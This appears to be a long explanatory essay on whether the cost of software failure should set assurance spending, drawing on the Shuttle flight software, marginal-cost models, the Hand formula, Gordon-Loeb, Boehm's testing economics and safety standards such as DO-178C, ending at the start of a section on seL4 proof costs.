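# Should the cost of software failure set how much is spent on assurance?

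## The argument that failure cost should set assurance effort

Software assurance is the work of establishing justified confidence that a computer system will behave as required. The term also covers the evidence for that confidence, such as test results, review records and proofs. Assurance effort is the money and staff time this work takes, plus the delay to release. A common economic argument ties the right amount of effort to the cost of failure. On this view, a developer should keep paying for assurance as long as the next dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss (the probability of a failure times the size of the loss). After that, the developer should release the software and deal with the remaining faults as they come to light, by fixing them or paying for the damage.

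A failure happens when a running system does something other than what its users require. The cause is usually a bug, a mistake in the program, which can be present for years before circumstances make it cause a failure. The cost of failure varies enormously. The Institute for Security and Technology (2020), in a report on nuclear command systems, counts deaths, damaged equipment, a failed mission and harm to a firm's reputation as losses, and lets the people with a stake in the system decide which ones matter.

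Verification is the part of assurance that checks whether a system meets its specification, the document that sets out what the system has to do. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) distinguishes this from validation, which checks whether the system operates correctly in its intended setting. A program can pass verification and still do the wrong thing if the specification was wrong. Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually checked by computer. In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on people other than the one whose decision causes it, as when a badly secured computer lets an attacker send spam to strangers.

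### The Shuttle software group

The group that wrote the flight software for NASA's Space Shuttle spent about as much effort on assurance as anyone has. *They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman, 1996) describes 260 people maintaining a 420,000-line program on $35 million a year. The last three versions of the program had one error each. Fishman wrote that a commercial program of similar complexity would have 5,000 errors, which is about twelve per thousand lines.

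About a third of the group's work came before anyone wrote code. One change, to let the Shuttle navigate by GPS, involved 6,366 lines of code, and its specification ran to 2,500 pages. Programmers and verifiers reported to separate bosses and competed to find errors. When they found one, the group searched for others like it. A rounding mistake that froze the Shuttle's robot arm in training software led them to eight similar passages of code, one of which could have cut the main antenna's link with the ground at a critical moment. Fishman attributes this effort to the stakes, because on every launch the software controlled a $4 billion vehicle and the lives of about six people.

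Fishman gives no source for the 5,000 commercial errors, and the Shuttle's "one error" means one error known at the time. Orr, who had worked on verifying the code, says in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (2015) that the primary flight software still contained over 300 errors when Challenger broke up in January 1986, and that engineers discovered them over the next 25 years. Fishman was writing ten years after Challenger, and by his account the group had cut its error rate by 90% in that decade, so he and Orr may both be right. The Institute for Security and Technology calls the popular claims of bug-free Shuttle software untrue but still regards the achievement as remarkable.

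The budget figure is also too low. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) put the total cost of maintaining and upgrading the flight software at well over $100 million a year, including about $24 million to run the laboratory that tested it.

### Why most software gets less

Programmers later debated Fishman's article online. One wrote that an ordinary company that worked this way would go out of business, because it would take longer than its competitors to produce a more expensive product, and most uses of software don't need the extra reliability. A software user objected strongly, saying that waiting on crashed programs, filing bug reports and chasing incompatibilities had taken up a considerable portion of their life. The user said their employer could save millions on technical support, and would pay extra for software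 that just worked if a manufacturer could back up the claim.

One participant replied that customers had made these buggy products some of the most successful in commercial history, and that anyone who thinks them a bad bargain has to explain why so many customers chose badly. Another treated quality as an optimization problem, in which spending a billion dollars too much is as expensive a mistake as spending a billion too little. Perfection would cost an infinite amount, so it cannot be the goal.

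Sales are weaker evidence than this suggests. They show that people preferred buggy software to the available alternatives, which often didn't include a more reliable product at a higher price. Buyers may also underestimate how much time unreliable software wastes, since they lose it a few minutes at a time. Buyers who want quality have trouble checking for it before purchase. One participant compared software to what economists call a market for lemons, in which buyers can't tell good products from bad and so pay only what a doubtful product is worth, which drives the good ones out.

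One participant also raised externalities. Some of the cost of an insecure machine falls on others on the network, who receive the spam and floods of hostile traffic that attackers send through it. The participant thought the best level of quality for everyone might therefore be higher than what the market provides, though still far short of perfect. Programs on this person's own machine crashed regularly, and they would not have paid much to prevent it.

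One critic objected that the Shuttle method is slow and limits features, as well as being expensive. An office would send back perfectly reliable software that had only half the functions it needed. That point holds, but the critic also considered the method acceptable for a program that stays unchanged for three decades, which does not describe the Shuttle. Its code changed roughly once a year, and the National Research Council counted 60,000 changed lines in the 1990 and 1991 upgrades alone.

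MacIver argues in *The economics of software correctness* that programmers know how to write more or less correct software, but nobody would buy it at a price that covered the cost, and a competitor would have had something on sale two years earlier. So firms ship their programs and let users find the bugs. This also costs money, because users write poor bug reports, some leave without reporting anything, and thieves keep useful bugs to themselves. A competently run firm therefore hunts for bugs until finding the next one costs more than leaving it to users. At any other defect rate, it could make more money by changing its process. "Buggy software is not a moral failing," he concludes, because firms never had the option of shipping correct software.

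MacIver sets NASA, aviation and medical technology apart because a bug there can cost billions or kill people. These fields still fit the argument that failure cost should set effort, since a very costly failure justifies a great deal of effort. By that reasoning, a crewed spacecraft warrants a group like the Shuttle's.

The short essay *Why software has bugs* extends this reasoning to predict that software will become correct as soon as people are willing to pay for correctness. It argues that processors with around a billion transistors are usually free of bugs because their makers spend vast sums on formal verification, and that most software has bugs because removing them isn't worth the price.

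That assumes spending money reliably produces correct software, and the evidence is mixed. The Institute for Security and Technology lists large government projects that spent heavily and got little. An airport baggage system cost $186 million and never worked correctly, and most of the failed systems for the tax service, the FBI and air traffic control cost at least ten times as much. The Institute attributes the Shuttle's record to NASA's close control of the work, careful planning before coding, and a culture that kept experts on the project. Fishman remarks that the Shuttle software group's most important practices, such as finishing the design before writing code, are not expensive. So a budget is a poor measure of how much assurance a project gets, and the argument has to account for what the spending achieves as well as its size.

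In *Why Verify Software?*, verification researcher Regehr gives a reason to count the cost of assurance that doesn't depend on what customers will pay for. If the goal were only to minimize the damage bugs cause, the best approach would be to get rid of the software, but nobody wants that because software brings so many benefits. Any sensible goal has to weigh damage against those benefits, and assurance then becomes one expense among others. This seems to me the hardest part of the argument to refute, and it applies to safety-critical systems as much as to word processors.

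### The argument applied to NASA

Some people have thought that even NASA overspent on software quality. Peter Norvig, a computer scientist who had worked at both Google and NASA, discussed why NASA might do better with cheaper, less reliable software in an interview for the book Coders at Work (Coders at Work, *Peter Norvig*). Cook (2009), in *Maybe NASA could use some buggy software*, quotes him as saying, "I think they might be better off with buggy software." Norvig had just cited a NASA administrator's view that the agency would get more done for the same money by flying more missions and letting some of them fail.

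Cook gives an example in which raising a mission's chance of success from 98% to 99% doubles its price. The same money then buys either one mission at 99% or two at 98%, and the pair averages 1.96 successes against 0.99. The example leaves out any loss beyond the price of the mission. The pair also averages 0.04 failures against 0.01. If a success is worth V and a failure does further damage L, the pair is the better purchase only if 0.97V is greater than 0.03L, which means L must be less than about 32 times V. An uncrewed probe would normally meet that condition, but a crewed flight might not. Commenters on the post made the same point, saying that a failure can kill people and cost tens of billions of dollars, and that the investigation can ground later missions for a year or more.

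Cook thinks Norvig's remark makes sense for uncrewed missions and is more careful about crewed ones. But he adds that if flawless software is too expensive to write for some task, an astronaut has to do the task by hand, and astronauts make mistakes too. A stricter software standard could therefore leave the crew less safe.

NASA's own managers applied the argument on a smaller scale. From 1988 an outside contractor checked the flight software independently of the firm that wrote it. By the early 1990s this work occupied 24 people and cost $3.2 million a year, and the Shuttle Program Office wanted to end it. The office said that it would keep the checks if money were not an issue, but that NASA could reasonably drop them if the risk they avoided did not justify the cost. The National Research Council committee that reviewed the plan judged the process inadequate without the checks, which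 it considered necessary to maintain NASA's stringent safety requirements for crewed vehicles, and NASA kept the checks. The office had weighed their cost against the risk they avoided, whereas the committee started from a standard the vehicle had to meet, and the two also disagreed about how much the checks achieved.

### Three claims and four premises

People who say that failure cost sets assurance effort may mean any of three things:

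- Markets do set it that way: competition pushes firms toward the level of effort at which more assurance would no longer pay for itself.
- A firm should set it that way, if it wants to make money.
- Society should want it set that way, because that level is best for everyone, counting users and bystanders as well as the firm.

These claims are easy to confuse. MacIver begins with what competent firms do and ends with a moral judgment. The participant who inferred from the success of buggy software that its makers had struck the right balance moved from a fact about markets to a judgment about what is best. A firm can maximize its profit while attacks made through its product harm strangers, so the advice to the firm can be sound when the claim about society is false. Firms can also misjudge their own interests, and then the description of the market is false even though the advice is sound.

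The full argument, the one that reaches a conclusion about what developers ought to do with everyone's interests in view, rests on four premises:

1. Assurance lowers the chance of failure by a knowable amount.
2. Developers can put failures right afterwards, by a fix or a payment.
3. Whoever chooses the effort bears the losses.
4. It is legitimate to add up losses to different people in money and trade them against savings.

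According to this argument, a developer should spend on assurance until one more dollar cuts expected loss by only one dollar.

Nobody can find the optimal level of assurance spending unless its effect on the chance of failure can be known. Regehr says that for verification to be shown to improve safety, the flaws it finds must be dangerous, ordinary testing must miss them, and the same money must buy less safety elsewhere. Managers must also not use the new confidence as a reason to speed up the schedule. He doubts that the usual references to exploding rockets meet this standard.

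A firm can justify shipping first and repairing later only on the premise that failures can be put right. An expected-loss calculation can in principle include an irreversible loss, provided someone can put a price on it. But releasing a program to see what happens makes sense only if the developer will still be able to act on what it learns. MacIver's firms can send out a corrected version next week, but the Shuttle group could not count on being able to correct a failure while the spacecraft was ascending.

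A firm that cares only about profit can ignore losses that fall on others, but those losses matter when deciding how much assurance is best for society. If all the losses come back to the firm, through lost customers or damages, its best choice may also be society's. Otherwise it will spend too little on assurance, however carefully it calculates.

Even a developer who bore every financial loss would still need the premise that losses can be added together. NASA paid for the Shuttle and would have paid to replace it, but the astronauts risked their lives. Anyone who said that $3.2 million a year was too much for independent checking had to treat a change in the astronauts' risk as a quantity that a saving elsewhere could outweigh.

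## How to calculate the optimal level of assurance

Suppose for now that all four premises hold. The best level of effort then follows from a short calculation. Write a for assurance effort, p(a) for the probability of failure after that much effort, and L for the loss if the system fails. The developer's total cost is

a + p(a) × L

which is the money spent on assurance plus the expected loss that remains. While the next dollar of effort lowers expected loss by more than a dollar, total cost is still falling. Once the next dollar saves less than that, total cost is rising. The minimum lies at the crossover, where one more dollar of effort cuts expected loss by exactly one dollar. In calculus this is −p′(a) × L = 1, where p′(a) is the slope of the probability curve.

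If even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, the best amount to spend is zero. The crossover is a reliable guide only when each dollar achieves less than the one before. If early spending achieves little, for example because a team first has to learn a new tool, the developer should also compare the total cost at the crossover with the cost of doing nothing.

### A worked example

Suppose a system has a 20% chance of failing without assurance, and each $1 million spent on assurance cuts the remaining probability by about 39%. If a is the amount spent in millions of dollars, the probability of failure is p(a) = 0.2 × e^(−0.5a). If a failure would cost $100 million, the expected loss before any assurance is $20 million. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

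| Effort | Probability of failure | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 12.1% | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| 2 | 7.4% | 7.4 | 9.4 |
| 3 | 4.5% | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 2.7% | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 1.6% | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 1.0% | 1.0 | 7.0 |

The first $1 million spent on assurance saves $7.9 million in expected losses. The fifth saves just over $1 million and the sixth about $0.65 million, so the developer should stop near $5 million. The exact optimum is where one more dollar of assurance saves one dollar of expected loss. Setting the marginal saving, 0.1 × e^(−0.5a) × L, equal to 1 gives a = 2 ln(L/10), which is 4.6 when L is 100.

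The same formula gives zero effort for a loss of $10 million, because the first dollar spent only breaks even. For a loss of $1,000 million, it gives $9.2 million. Each tenfold rise in the loss adds $4.6 million of effort.

The remaining expected loss is $2 million in all three cases. On this curve, how much another dollar of assurance saves depends only on how much expected loss remains. It saves $10 when $20 million remains and $1 when $2 million remains. The developer therefore stops spending when the remaining expected loss reaches $2 million, however large the loss was to begin with. The probability of failure at that point falls from 20% to 2% to 0.2% across the three cases.

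Small errors in spending cost little in this example. A developer facing the $100 million loss who spends a million too much or too little ends up only $0.2 million to $0.3 million worse off. Misjudging the size of the loss costs more, especially when the estimate is too low. A developer who prepares for a $1,000 million loss when the true loss is $100 million ends up about $2.8 million worse off. One who makes the opposite mistake spends $4.6 million, leaves an expected loss of $20 million, and ends up $13.4 million worse off. A developer who is unsure of the loss by a factor of ten therefore has some reason to lean toward the higher figure.

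### The returns curve matters as much as the loss

The logarithm in that answer comes from the shape of the curve. Suppose instead that p(a) = 0.2/(1 + a). The first million still halves the probability of failure, but halving it again takes two million more, and the next halving takes another four. The optimal spending is a = √(0.2L) − 1, so it grows roughly with the square root of the loss.

| Loss ($ million) | Effort, first curve | Expected loss left | Effort, second curve | Expected loss left |
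|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 13.1 | 14.1 |
| 10,000 | 13.8 | 2.0 | 43.7 | 44.7 |

Effort rises with the cost of failure on both curves, but far less than proportionally. Someone who knows only that a failure would cost $10 billion can't tell whether to spend $14 million or $44 million on assurance.

Making assurance effort proportional to the cost of failure is optimal only when each doubling of effort lowers the probability of failure by the same number of percentage points. This relationship can hold only over a limited range, because a probability cannot fall below zero. A manager who doubles the assurance budget because the cost of failure has doubled is assuming this relationship, probably without having thought about it.

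*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) gives an example in which the best level of spending depends more on how quickly protection reduces the expected loss than on how large that loss is. An imaginary appliance maker groups its data into sets by the cost and likelihood of a breach, then adds protection to each set in steps of $1 million as long as the next step pays for itself. Two of the sets would each cost $100 million if breached. The set with a 20% chance of a breach gets $4 million of protection, while the set with an 80% chance gets only $3 million, even though its expected loss is four times as large. The example assumes that spending reduces expected loss fastest where security is worst, so the first $1 million removes $70 million of expected loss from the weaker set, and little is left to gain after the third.

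Assurance work may not be able to reduce some of the risk. For example, a proof that software meets its specification does not remove mistakes in the specification. Suppose that one percentage point of the original 20% cannot be reduced, and that the rest falls along the first curve. With $1,000 million at stake, the best effort is still about $9.1 million, but the remaining expected loss is $12 million, including $10 million that no amount of checking could remove. The rule sets the effort for a system that the developer is going to release. To decide whether to release it, the developer would compare the total cost at the optimum (here about $21 million) with what the system is worth.

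### The Hand formula

American law uses a version of the same rule to decide whether someone was negligent. It comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 a barge called the Anna C, loaded with flour, lay at a pier in New York Harbor. A tug's crew undid a line while fetching another barge, several barges drifted away, and the Anna C sank. Its owner employed a bargee to look after it, but the bargee wasn't aboard.

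Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P times L. Hand concluded that it was fair to require a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight.

If a court compares the total cost of precautions with the total expected loss, the formula can require too much assurance or too little. On the first curve, with a loss of $100 million, the expected loss before any assurance (P times L) is $20 million. A court would call a developer negligent for leaving out a $15 million assurance program, because the program costs less than the expected loss, even though its last $10.4 million would save only $2 million. But a developer who considered only a $25 million program could do no assurance without being found negligent,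 because that program costs more than the expected loss, even though the first $4.6 million would have saved $18 million.

The comparison therefore has to be made separately for each additional precaution. *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care* describes the test as one in which the court weighs what a precaution would have cost the defendant against how much it changes the probability of the accident and how much it reduces the loss if the accident happens anyway. The worked example held the loss fixed, but the same calculation can easily include a smaller loss. If a system has a 2% chance of failing, a backup that cuts the loss from $100 million to $40 million saves $1.2 million in expectation, so it is worth buying if it costs less than that.

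Feldman and Kim (2005), in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that Hand's test differed somewhat from the one economists now attribute to him. They model the case as a game in which each party chooses its precautions in light of what the others will do. They find that Hand's version could lead to inefficient levels of care, or place liability on the opposite side from the one he chose. The harbor accident shows why the number of parties matters, since the value of having a bargee aboard depended on how carefully the tug's crew handled the lines. Software often has the same structure. A fault in a shared component may get past both its developers and the companies that built products on it, and the value of each group's testing depends on how much the other does.

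The marginal form of the Hand test requires little data, because a court only needs to know the cost and effect of one precaution that the defendant left out. A developer planning a budget, however, has to estimate the returns curve over the whole range of effort it might choose, before anything has gone wrong.

### The Gordon-Loeb model and its 37% ceiling

The best-known calculation of this kind in computer security comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002). In it, a firm decides how much to spend on protecting a set of information, such as a customer list. If the firm adds no security, an attack succeeds with probability v. L is the cost of a breach multiplied by the probability of an attack, so the expected loss before any new spending is vL. The firm then chooses its spending by the same marginal rule as above.

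They assume that each extra dollar lowers the probability of a breach by less than the dollar before, and that enough spending can bring the probability as close to zero as the firm likes, but never to zero. They also assume that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it values a gamble the same as a certain payment equal to the gamble's average payoff, and that it already has some security in place, so new spending involves no fixed cost.

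Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of curve, optimal spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. Both curves above belong to these families. The first reaches this limit at a potential loss of about $27 million, where optimal spending is $2 million and the expected loss is $5.4 million. The second peaks at 25%, at a potential loss of $20 million. Beyond these peaks, the share falls as the potential loss grows. At a potential loss of $1,000 million, optimal spending on the first curve is less than 5% of the expected loss.

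Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, found that the ceiling holds more generally, whenever the curve is log-convex. This means that each extra dollar cuts the remaining probability by the same percentage as the previous dollar or by a smaller one. If the optimal spending is a and it leaves an expected loss of E, then under the marginal rule the last dollar cuts expected loss by one dollar, which is a fraction 1/E of what remains. Log-convexity means that every earlier dollar cut expected loss by at least that fraction, so the expected loss before any spending was at least E × e^(a/E). Dividing a by this original loss gives at most (a/E) × e^(−a/E), and x × e^(−x) is never greater than 1/e.

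Lelarge also gives a reason to expect curves like this. Suppose a buyer can choose among many protections, each of which stops a fixed fraction of the attacks that get past the others. If the buyer buys the best-value protections first, and can buy part of a protection, the resulting curve is log-convex. Code review and testing would fit this description if each caught a fixed fraction of the bugs, regardless of what the other had caught. They fit it less well if both tend to miss the same bugs.

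Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling held for every curve that met their assumptions. Willemson showed that it does not in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*. He considers threats that a firm can eliminate by spending a finite sum b, where the probability of a breach is v(1 − z/b)^k as spending z rises to b. With k just above 2, the optimal spending can be close to 50% of the expected loss. To meet the original assumptions, he replaces the end of the curve with a tail that never reaches zero, which doesn't change the optimum. Lower values of k give higher shares, about 79% at k = 1.1 and nearly 100% as k approaches 1. These require dropping only the condition that the curve's second derivative is continuous, a technical condition Willemson considers unnecessary.

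This counterexample matters for software because some assurance work can be finished. If a team proves that a program is free of a certain kind of error, and the proof and its assumptions are sound, no errors of that kind remain. The last part of that work may be worth as much as the first, so Willemson's curve arguably describes such a project better than either of the two curves worked through above.

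Optimal spending can also exceed the ceiling when there are fixed costs. In the worked example with $100 million at stake, spending $4.6 million on effort reduces the total cost, including expected loss, from $20 million to $6.6 million. The developer would therefore pay up to $13.4 million in advance for tools and training if it couldn't start without them. If these cost $13 million, total spending would be 88% of the original expected loss and still be worthwhile, but if they cost $14 million, the developer should spend nothing.

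The Gordon-Loeb model also treats the chance of an attack as fixed. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also weighs costs and benefits. The defender's optimal spending can then jump between a large amount and nothing, and it can be as high as the entire potential loss. The paper finds that the Gordon-Loeb figures are too low over broad ranges of initial vulnerability.

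None of this affects the marginal rule. The rule alone limits spending only to 100% of the expected loss, since a developer who spent more would have done better to spend nothing. The 37% figure applies only to certain curves, and Willemson points out that there is no reason to think Gordon and Loeb's families of curves describe any real case.

To use Gordon and Loeb's model, a firm has to know the value of its information, the chance of an attack, the chance that an attack succeeds and how much spending reduces that chance. Gordon and Loeb say that no simple procedure yields the probabilities, and *Investing in Cybersecurity* also says that there is no absolute procedure for learning how productive the next dollar will be. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. They argue that a decision-maker facing a catastrophic loss would no longer be risk-neutral,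 and that the best level of spending rises with aversion to risk. Their result about protecting customer lists therefore does little to justify a limit on spending where a failure could be disastrous.

### A start-up, a routine business and high finance

LiGuo Huang and Barry Boehm made the main attempt to quantify the rule for software quality in general. Their *Determining how much software assurance is enough?* (2005) balances the risk of testing too little against the risk of testing too much, and applies the method to a start-up, a routine business and a high-finance operation. Their *How Much Software Quality Investment Is Enough* (2006) uses the same approach to decide when to stop testing and release a product. Both papers use COCOMO II to estimate cost and COQUALMO to estimate defects.

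*Automating Value-Based Software Engineering (VBSE)*, a conference talk by Boehm (2004), gives figures for the three cases. There are five levels of reliability, and moving up from the lowest adds between 12% and 54% to test time. As testing increases, the probability of loss falls from 1.0 to 0.06. The size of the loss starts at 0.33 for the start-up, 1 for the routine business and 3 for high finance, and it also falls with more testing. But the market share lost by releasing late rises from 0.008 at the lowest level to 1.0 at the highest. Multiplying the probability of loss by its size and adding the lost market share gives these totals.

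| Reliability level | Added test time | Start-up | Routine business | High finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0% | 0.34 | 1.01 | 3.01 |
| Low | 12% | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Nominal | 22% | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| High | 34% | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Very high | 54% | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

The start-up does equally well at the low and nominal levels. The routine business and high finance both do best at nominal, though the next level up is almost as good for high finance. A ninefold difference in the cost of failure therefore moves the best choice by less than one full level.

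That result depends heavily on the market risk, which is the same for all three and more than triples with each step up in assurance. The totals leave out the cost of testing, so lost market share is the only reason they include for doing less of it. On these figures, a bank writing software for its own use, with no rival that might release first, would have no reason to stop below the top level.

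Boehm also compares two ways of testing the high-finance system. Value-based testing checks the most important features first, and the table is based on it. Value-neutral testing treats every test as equally important, so the size of the potential loss falls more slowly. With the same amount at stake, value-neutral testing moves the best level up from nominal to high and raises the lowest achievable total from 0.32 to 0.42, so the developer tests more and carries more risk.

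The method needs estimates of the project's size, its defect rate, the loss a failure would cause, and the market share that would be lost to delay. The first two are the easiest to estimate. COCOMO II was fitted to 161 past projects, and the example uses a standard rate of 60 defects introduced per thousand lines of code. The probabilities and sizes of the losses are harder to estimate and, according to the 2005 paper, sometimes difficult to quantify.

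### When to stop testing

Models of when to stop testing apply the marginal rule to testing time. Converting MacIver's stopping point for bug hunting into a release date requires estimating how quickly the remaining testing will find bugs.

Okumoto and Goel proposed a simple model in 1980 for deciding when to stop testing software and release it. It assumes that testers find a constant fraction of the remaining bugs in each period, so they find fewer as testing goes on. Suppose a program starts with 100 bugs and testers find them at a rate of 10% of the remainder per week. Fixing a bug costs $1,000 before release and $11,000 after it, so each bug caught in testing saves $10,000. Each week of testing costs $20,000 in wages and delayed sales. At the start, testers find about ten bugs a week, which saves $100,000. After about 16 weeks, 20 bugs remain and the weekly saving has fallen to $20,000.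 The firm should then release the program, because further testing would cost more than it saves.

If each bug caught in testing saved $100,000, the firm would test for 39 weeks and release with two bugs left. A saving ten times as large justifies 23 more weeks of testing, the same logarithmic pattern as in the first worked example. The starting number of bugs affects how long testing takes but not how many bugs the firm should leave. A program with 200 bugs would need about seven more weeks to get down to the same 20.

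IBM's *When am I done testing?* describes the same trade-off in business terms. More testing should reduce the lost revenue and maintenance costs that a failure would bring, but the business loses the benefit of the release while it waits. Early in development there is a strong case for waiting, because the product does little yet and would have many defects to fix.

The simple model's weakest point is that it treats all bugs as equal, and an illustration in Boehm's talk shows how much this can matter. In it, complete testing has a value of 100. A tool that generates tests without regard to their importance has to run all of them to deliver its full benefit, for a net gain of 20. Testers who start with the most valuable features get 88% of the value from the first 30% of the tests, for a net gain of 58. They stop there because the next 10% of the tests would cost 10 and add only 6 in value.

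To use a stopping model, a firm needs a log of when its testers found each bug. It uses the log to estimate how quickly testers are finding bugs and how many remain. It also needs to know the cost of fixing a bug before release, the cost of fixing one after release, and the cost of delaying release by a week. The log is useful only if the testers run the program much as its users will. The model also assumes that repairs don't introduce new bugs.

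## What higher assurance costs and how safety standards assign it

Every model in the previous section requires estimates of the chance of failure, the size of the loss and the effect of more work. Software safety standards require much less information. An analyst judges how severe the consequences of a failure could be, then looks up the required work in a table. The best-known of these standards is DO-178C, the guidance that aviation regulators recognize for software aboard aircraft.

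### From hazard to workload in aircraft software

Before anyone designs the software, engineers use a companion guideline called ARP4754B to work out how the aircraft's systems could contribute to a failure and what each failure would do to the aircraft and the people in it. According to LDRA's technical briefing on DO-178C, the severity of those effects determines a design assurance level, and the engineers then allocate levels to the subsystems. The software's level depends on the worst effect its misbehavior could have, and it determines which objectives the developer has to meet. Rapita Systems counts the objectives as follows.

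| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

A catastrophic failure could kill several people and destroy the aircraft. Moving from level D to level C adds 36 objectives. Moving from C to A adds only nine more but quadruples the number that need an independent check, which Ansys explains is a check by someone who did not produce the item under review. The number of objectives is therefore a poor guide to cost.

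An objective in DO-178C is something the developer has to show. NASA researchers examined the reasoning behind the standard in a report for the FAA, the American aviation regulator. They found that at level D the developer must show, among other things, that the software's requirements comply with the larger system's, that the finished program meets the software's requirements, and that it works on the computer that will run it. DO-178C lists suggested activities for meeting each objective, but a developer may use others if the certification authority agrees.

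IEC 61508, a general standard that the car, rail and nuclear industries use or adapt, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). *Processes for Software in Safety Critical Systems* (Benediktsson, Hunter and McGettrick, 2001) describes the range of failure probabilities that the standard assigns to each level. A protection system that acts only in an emergency may fail, on average, once in 10 to 100 emergencies at SIL1 and once in 10,000 to 100,000 at SIL4.

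The standard also highly recommends coding standards, design reviews and functional tests at SIL1, and adds formal methods and proofs at SIL4. A developer who wants to leave out a highly recommended technique must write down why and get the assessor's agreement.

### What the tables leave out

These tables can agree with the economic rule. On the first curve in the previous section, a loss ten times as large required a failure probability one-tenth as high, and each step up in IEC 61508 also cuts the permitted probability tenfold. The table and the formula would give similar answers if failures at each level cost ten times as much as those one level down and assurance work were equally productive on every system.

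The tables are the same whether or not those conditions hold. Two programs at level A have the same 71 objectives even if reducing risk by the same amount costs ten times as much for one as for the other. Level A is also the highest level, so a still worse failure adds no objectives.

Cost does play a limited role. Benediktsson and colleagues note that IEC 61508 applies the British legal principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires developers to reduce risk further where the cost is manageable. Cost probably also influenced the committee's decision to strongly recommend formal proof only at the top level. But once the table exists, a developer can't get a lower level by showing that the work is expensive.

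The main attraction of assigning objectives by level is that a developer can't use an economic argument to reduce them. A manager with a deadline can lower the spending figure from the economic formula by changing any of several estimates that nobody can check. In the example with $100 million at stake, reducing the assumed initial chance of failure from 20% to 10% cuts the best amount to spend from $4.6 million to $3.2 million. NASA's Shuttle Program Office argued from cost when it tried to end independent checking. At level A, the objectives don't depend on cost, and an auditor can check them one at a time.

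A published standard also gets more scrutiny than one developer's calculation. SRI, an American research institute, makes this point about safety cases in a report on assurance cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It lets the developer choose the analyses and put effort where it seems most useful. But few people outside the project may ever review it, whereas a whole industry examines its guidelines. As a compromise, SRI recommends that developers adapt templates that the community has already reviewed.

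Coarse levels need not waste much, either. In the earlier example, overestimating the loss tenfold cost the developer far less than underestimating it tenfold, so it makes sense to set each level's requirement for the worst failures in that level.

The objection is that the standards may require the wrong work. The NASA researchers found that neither DO-178C nor its supporting documents explain why meeting a given set of objectives is enough. In many places, the best justification they could reconstruct was that showing these things is sufficient for this level. A developer therefore can't tell which objectives reduce risk most for their cost, or whether the same money would do more good elsewhere. In *Safe Software*, Wong, Demel and colleagues (2011) found no consensus on how to achieve safety assurance cost-effectively, despite the abundance of standards. SRI calls civil aircraft extraordinarily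 safe but says of the practices behind that record, "we do not really know why they are effective". Graydon and Holloway say the same of software safety standards in general in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*.

Required work can also crowd out useful work. *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, from Galois, a company that sells formal verification, describes a maker of high-assurance systems that saw no benefit in a tool that would make its product more correct, because it didn't win or lose sales on reliability. It did have a problem with compliance testing, because its engineers had to write by hand the millions of tests it needed to sell the product at all.

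### What the higher levels cost

Most published figures for the cost of higher assurance levels are estimates. *The Cost of Quality* (Ganssle, 2012) reports a study by Benediktsson that used the COCOMO cost model to estimate effort at each IEC 61508 level. In the model, SIL3 software takes about 1.7 times as much effort as an ordinary product. But a highly disciplined organization, at level 4 of the five-level Capability Maturity Model, could finish projects in little more than half the usual time. Such an organization could therefore build SIL3 software for about what an ordinary one spends on software with no safety role.

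The 2001 paper by Benediktsson and colleagues allows a rough comparison of how reliability requirements and an organization's maturity affect effort. In COCOMO II, software whose failure would risk lives takes 1.26 times the effort of software with a normal reliability requirement. For a program of 100,000 lines, an organization at the bottom of the maturity scale needs 1.43 times the effort of one at the top, and an organization at level 4 needs 1.07 times. Multiplying the factors gives 1.35 for life-critical software from the level 4 organization and 1.43 for ordinary software from the least mature one, so the life-critical software takes slightly less effort.

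On these figures, the mature organization still pays 26% extra for the life-critical version, because it would also write ordinary software more cheaply. The savings from maturity are therefore a reason to improve the organization whatever it builds. Maturity is also less common than the calculation might suggest. In trials of a similar rating scheme in the late 1990s, only 10% of the engineering processes behind highly safety-critical software reached level 4, even though the participants were volunteers.

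Estimates for aircraft software are similar. *Toyota's Expensive Software* (2014) reports that most experts put level A at about twice the cost of typical commercial firmware, the software built into devices. It also cites Vance Hilderman's claim, based on data from about 150 avionics programs, that level A costs 65% more than level E, including certification. The article puts ordinary firmware at $20 to $40 a line, which would make level A at most $80 a line. It warns that the data are sparse and proprietary.

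If these figures are roughly right, the extra cost of a high level is modest compared with the losses it guards against. Moving from level E to level A raises the number of objectives the developer must meet from zero to 71, but less than doubles the cost.

### The cost of proving seL4 correct

Formal proof costs more. The most detailed accounts of its cost concern seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can do. Its developers proved that about 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein and colleagues, 2014) breaks down the effort.

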